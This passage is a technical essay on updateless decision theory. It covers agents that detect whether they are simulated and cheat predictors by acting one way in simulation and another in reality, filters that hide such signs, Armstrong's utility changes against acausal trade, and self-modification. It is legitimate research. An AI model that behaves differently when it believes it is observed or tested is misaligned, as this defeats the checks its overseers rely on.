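Whether such an agent cheats depends on what it believes about predictors. Let v be its prior probability that the predictor checks the responses to both clocks, and makes a favourable forecast only if the agent would cooperate either way. As before, c is what a real agent saves by defecting, and G is how much a favourable forecast is worth to a defector. Cheating then changes the agent's expected payoff by c − v × G, so the agent does better to cooperate whatever it sees when

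v > c/G

The threshold is 0.1% in Newcomb's problem, 1% in counterfactual mugging and 50% in the prisoner's dilemma with a copying opponent. It falls further if the copy sometimes misses the sign. At a recognition rate of 0.9995, cheating in Newcomb's problem was profitable, but a chance of slightly more than 1 in 2,000 that the predictor checks is enough to make it a losing policy. (These thresholds, like the payoffs for a filtered agent below, are original illustrations.)

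### An agent that ignores the sign

A designer could instead hide the sign from the part of the agent that chooses:

```
def filtered_agent(observation):
    # delete the clock before choosing
    return agent(remove_clock(observation))
```

Both calls now give the agent the same input, so it is back in the original Newcomb problem and takes one box. It can't cheat by taking one box in the simulation and both in reality, and it can't be persuaded that its choice in the simulation doesn't count.

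If the predictor can read the agent's responses to both clocks, the filter adds nothing, because an agent without one can simply choose to take one box in both cases. The filter helps when there are too many possible signs for the predictor to check every response. Checking a filter only means inspecting the place where observations enter the program and then running one copy. Suppose that some predictors do this, and leave the box empty for any agent without a filter:

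| Agent | Predictor checks nothing | Predictor checks both responses | Predictor checks for a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, cheats | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| No filter, always takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Filter, takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The agent in the middle row would never have cheated, but the predictor in the last column can't tell, so it gets nothing.

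Before the forecast, an agent deciding whether to install a filter has to weigh the first column against the last. If the predictor checks for a filter with probability w and otherwise checks nothing, an agent that installs one gains $999,000 with probability w and loses $1,000 otherwise. Installing the filter is worthwhile if w exceeds 0.001.

A filter helps the agent only if the predictor can verify that it exists. Otherwise the forecast is the same with or without it, and against a careless predictor the agent gives up $1,000 for nothing. Announcing the filter doesn't help, since a cheat would make the same announcement. The predictor also has to know that the filter will still be there when the real agent chooses, because an agent that can remove it before then effectively has no filter.

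Filtering out signs of being real can also hide useful information. For example, a clock that could reveal whether the agent is simulated may also show that the building closes in five minutes. If a device shows two players a simulation of their prisoner's dilemma, seeing the simulation is a sign that they are real. A filter that hid it would also hide how the other player had behaved, which is the evidence a cautious player most wants.

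It's also hard to know what to delete. The agent may remember looking at the clock, or notice that it is hungrier than it should be at the displayed time, and the deletion will miss any sign the designer didn't think of. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) describes a general version of this problem. If an agent uses everything it knows to decide which information to consider, its choice already depends on all of that information. To avoid this, it has to decide what to ignore while it still knows very little.

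### Rewards that depend on being switched on

Another approach changes the agent's goals and leaves its observations alone. In *Acausal trade barriers*, Armstrong (2015) looked for a way to stop AIs from cooperating through *acausal trade*, in which agents that can't affect each other cooperate because each expects the other to reason as it does.

His example has two AIs that never meet. Clippy wants paperclips and Stapley wants staples. Each can defect, which makes one of the item it wants, or cooperate, which makes ten of the item the other wants. They reason identically and know they will make the same choice, so both cooperate, and each gets ten of the item it wants instead of one.

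Now suppose that a chance event X switches Clippy on. X is almost certain to happen, so allowing for its failure hardly affects Clippy's other plans. If p is the number of paperclips, Armstrong replaces Clippy's utility function with

p′ = p − E(p | ¬X)

The subtracted term is the number of paperclips to expect if X fails and Clippy never runs. He does the same for Stapley, with a separate event. Stapley can't find out whether Clippy is running, so if it is a cooperator it makes ten paperclips either way:

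| | Paperclips | Paperclips if Clippy never runs | Clippy's new utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both AIs now defect. One reader summed up the change as caring about one's own positive impact on the number of paperclips rather than the number itself. Another worried that Clippy might replace every other paperclip maker with its own subagents to take credit for their work. The formula seems to avoid this problem. If a factory would have made ten paperclips without Clippy, and the subagent Clippy replaces it with also makes ten, Clippy's credit is 10 − 10 = 0.

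A third reader asked when such an agent would behave differently from one that values only what it directly causes. Armstrong answered that it would do so when trading with agents that can check whether it exists. If Stapley made paperclips only after confirming that Clippy was running, those paperclips would depend on X, and Clippy would count them.

The same formula can remove the reason to pay in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that on heads the predictor puts the $10,000 into a fund the agent cares about, whether or not the real agent ever runs. A paying policy is worth $4,950, but if the real agent never runs, the fund's expected gain is still $5,000. Subtracting this gives paying a new utility of −$50, so the agent refuses. In Newcomb's problem the formula changes nothing, because nobody collects the million if the agent never runs, so there is nothing to subtract.

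### When the switch is simulated too

Armstrong later found a gap. The agent may be in a simulation, in which case so is the event that switched it on. Whoever runs the simulation can then base their actions on whether the simulated agent ran and how it chose. From the agent's point of view, any rewards they give result from its being switched on, so the subtraction doesn't remove them. An agent that doesn't know whether it is real will take these rewards into account, which amounts to acausal trade again.

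In counterfactual mugging, the predictor's copy of the agent can reason that if its own simulated switch had failed, the predictor would have had no answer and paid nothing. The copy can therefore count the full $10,000 in favor of paying. An agent that sees tails and thinks it is equally likely to be real or the copy expects to gain $4,950 by paying, which removes the barrier to paying.

Armstrong proposes fixing this by writing physics into the agent's goal. For example, the agent would value human flourishing only in a universe that roughly follows the known laws of physics, lasts for at least some number of trillions of years, and limits how fast information can travel. A simulation run with little computing power would not meet these conditions. A simulation detailed enough to meet them would be indistinguishable from the real world, and Armstrong accepts that the people in it would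 matter morally. He also accepts that the agent will act badly if we really are in a simulation.

A strict version would make the agent incompetent whenever something strange happened. If every electron in the universe spoke with the voice of God, it would put this down to a quantum fluke, because no other explanation would leave it anything to care about. So Armstrong suggests multiplying utility by a realism factor r(w), close to 1 for plausible worlds and much lower for miraculous or obviously simulated ones. The agent then maximises

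Σ P(w) × r(w) × U(w)

If the agent can't influence r, this is the same as giving simulated worlds a lower prior. Armstrong adds that realistic worlds must keep much more total weight than simulated ones, and that ordinary events mustn't shift the balance much.

Grounding an agent's goal in physics protects it against simulators who offer rewards inside the simulation. A copy of Clippy with such a goal would see very little value in a simulated warehouse of paperclips. But many simulators offer rewards outside the simulation. Omega puts real money in a real box, and the humans in Matolcsi's proposal offer simulated AIs ten real planets for sparing the Earth. Those planets are in a universe that obeys physics, so they count in full toward a goal grounded in physics, and the AI has as much reason to accept the offer as it did before the repair.

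A designer could respond by applying r to anything the agent brings about from within a simulation, wherever the result ends up. If the AI is real, it loses one planet by sparing the Earth, so it would accept the simulators' offer when 10 × s × r is greater than 1 − s, where s is its credence that it is in one of these simulations. At s = 0.5, an r below 0.1 is enough to make it refuse. At s = 0.999, r has to be below about 0.0001, and the simulators can also raise their offer. Armstrong recommends a bounded utility function partly because it limits how much value anyone can promise.

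This broader discount would also make the agent do worse with honest predictors. In Newcomb's problem with a stopped clock, the copy would value the real million at r × $1,000,000. With any positive r, the copy still prefers to take one box, unless it values some other option more. But at r = 0 it has no reason to care which forecast it causes, and the real agent may find an empty box. A factor low enough to defeat every bribe therefore brings back the failure that policy selection had removed.

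### How early to fix the policy

All of these designs require the agent or its designer to commit to a policy before knowing the facts. Committing earlier makes the agent harder to manipulate, but it also means choosing the policy with less information.

In the $50,000 version of counterfactual mugging, for example, paying on a stopped clock is a good policy for an agent that assigns forgery a probability of 1%, but it is ruinous if the true probability is 40%. An agent that plays many rounds could plan to stop paying once it catches a forger. UDT will choose that plan if its prior gives dishonest assistants a significant probability, but it will keep paying if its prior gives them none.

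Soto worries about this kind of lock-in. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updateless agents have no need to avoid information, because they can learn anything and then respond as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the difficulty is deciding beforehand, from the agent's prior, which acts should depend on which facts. Making its acts depend on more facts lets the agent respond well to surprises but also lets others steer it. No rule settles how much dependence is best for every prior, so agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash.

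In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who always swerves for an aggressive opponent gives opponents a reason to be aggressive. But if both drivers try to prevent this by committing to drive straight before they learn anything about each other, they crash. Soto doesn't expect greater intelligence alone to solve this problem. As a Go player improves, it gets easier for them to beat a human but not a copy of themselves, and bargaining may be more like playing against the copy.

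As a compromise, one commenter proposed that an agent update on the results of calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It loses money when a predictor replaces the coin with a digit of pi, but the commenter was willing to accept that. Soto replied that there may be no clear line between calculation and observation, and that other agents might not show the same restraint.

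In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) face an extreme form of the problem. They want UDT to cover uncertainty about mathematics, using a method that starts with crude probabilities and improves them as it computes. The earliest probabilities can be almost anything, so commitments based on them would be close to arbitrary. They want an agent that keeps to its prior only where doing so brings some advantage, and they illustrate this with a new version of counterfactual mugging.

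In this version the predictor asks for $10 if a coin lands heads, and on tails it gives $100 to an agent that would have paid. The coin is biased, every bias is equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses first. What the agent should do depends on which question the predictor asks about it:

- If the predictor asks what the agent would do after seeing these particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten practice heads in a row, the estimate is 11/12, so it should refuse.
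- If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should always pay. Paying after a given sequence costs at most $10 when that sequence occurs, and adds an expected $50 by raising the average.

The agent should use the evidence if the predictor's forecast accounts for it, and otherwise ignore it. More generally, if UDT's response to an observation has a negligible effect on how likely each observation is and on what the agent gets after other observations, UDT acts as an ordinary updating agent would. The agent's response to a running clock meets this condition if the predictor is careless, but not if the predictor checks it.

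### Revising a prior that left something out

A prior can also fail because the agent never thought of some possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, calls an agent *closed-minded* if it keeps its old policy when a new possibility occurs to it. An *open-minded* agent works out the prior it should have had at the start, given what it can now conceive of. It then switches to the policy that is best under that prior, as far as its past acts allow.

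One example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a perfect predictor who moves first. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. If she would dare whatever happens, a normal predictor foresees this and swerves. But the predictor might be crazy and always dare. If the prior probability of this is k, always daring is worth −10 × k, and swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1. Alice should therefore swerve if k is above 0.1.

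Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors and plans always to dare. Then the predictor dares, and she realizes it might be crazy. Suppose she now decides that she should have set k at one half, which gives her plan a value of −5. She swerves if she is open-minded, but if she is closed-minded she still dares and crashes.

However, a normal predictor can exploit the open-minded Alice by daring to make her think of the crazy type and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues describe a third kind of agent that revises its policy only when this wouldn't expose it to exploitation, but they prefer the open-minded one. Swerving is the better policy by the prior Alice now endorses, even though some predictors will exploit it.

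In a comment on *In defense of open-minded UDT*, one of the proposal's originators says that it also allowed an agent to revise its prior after reflecting on how priors should be set, not just after discovering new possibilities. That covers an agent that had thought of forged clocks but gave them an absurdly low probability for a bad reason.

An open-minded agent is harder to rely on when some sign distinguishes a simulation from reality. Suppose it has always planned to take one box, then realises that a stopped clock could mark a simulation. It will ask what it should have planned had it known this, and if it thinks the predictor is careless, it will conclude that it should cheat. A con artist can also prompt the agent to reconsider its plan by suggesting that it is being simulated. The suggestion does less harm if the agent gives that idea the probability it deserved all along, allowing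 for the chance that someone would fake the evidence.

Macé and colleagues list three reasons an open-minded agent might close its mind. Revision may take too much computation, the agent may expect to acquire beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, or others may treat it differently for being open to revision, for instance because a fixed policy may be easier to simulate. The third reason is also the reason for a visible filter, so an agent could stay open-minded about most things but not about clocks.

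### Whether an agent would keep its rule

A designer also has to ask whether the agent would change its own decision rule if it could. In a comment on Soto's post, Wei Dai mentioned agents that predict their own later choices and plan around them. These agents never break a plan, but before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, they would rewrite themselves to pay if they could.

Demski and colleagues say that an agent *trusts* its later self if it wouldn't modify that self when given the chance. They offer their theorems as sketches. The simplest concerns UDT1.1 and assumes that payoffs depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. For example, instead of rewiring itself with a soldering iron, a robot could pretend to, then act as the rewired robot would have acted.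 The payoffs are the same, so self-modification is never strictly better.

This also applies to agents that cheat. Under the theorem, UDT1.1 has no reason to stop defecting in reality when that is its best policy, and it can ignore the clock without a filter when ignoring it is best. A filter helps only if the theorem's assumption fails, as it does when a predictor rewards filtered agents more than unfiltered ones that behave the same way.

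The proof doesn't cover an agent that already has a filter, because the agent must be able to choose the imitating policy. No policy that treats both clocks alike can imitate "Remove the filter, then take both boxes if the clock is running." If the agent thinks predictors almost never check, it would expect to gain up to $1,000 by removing the filter. A designer who wants the filter to last must therefore make it impossible to remove or build an agent that expects checks. A predictor must also look for plans to remove the filter.

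Demski and colleagues find their first theorem unsatisfying because an agent that chooses its whole policy in one step never has to trust a later self, whereas realistic agents must do some new thinking when a situation arises. Demski and colleagues therefore turn to UDT 1.0, Dai's first version, which chooses one response at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks a UDT 1.0 agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of choosing, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other choice is green, it presses red.

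Their second theorem assumes such traps away, which they admit explains little. The third uses narrower assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes one response, to a different observation from the one the agent is facing, and can't force another modification.
- Making a modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it when the new response was already in place.
- The agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best it could get by choosing both responses now.
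- It is certain that the later response it picks alone would also be the one it picked if it chose both together.
- It knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though not which acts that will lead to.

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself either. Demski and colleagues consider the third assumption too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

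A predictor that checks the responses to both clocks can cause a problem like the one with the buttons. Suppose UDT 1.0 sees the running clock and assigns probability k to taking one box if the clock had stopped. If its present choice doesn't affect k, taking one box is worth k × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. An agent that is more than 99.9% sure it would have taken both therefore takes both now, though it would change its other response if it could. It gets $1,000, while a better-coordinated agent would get $1,000,000. Demski and colleagues note that if both button choices looked the same to UDT 1.0, it would press green every time. Hiding the clock likewise leaves the agent only one response to choose, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000.
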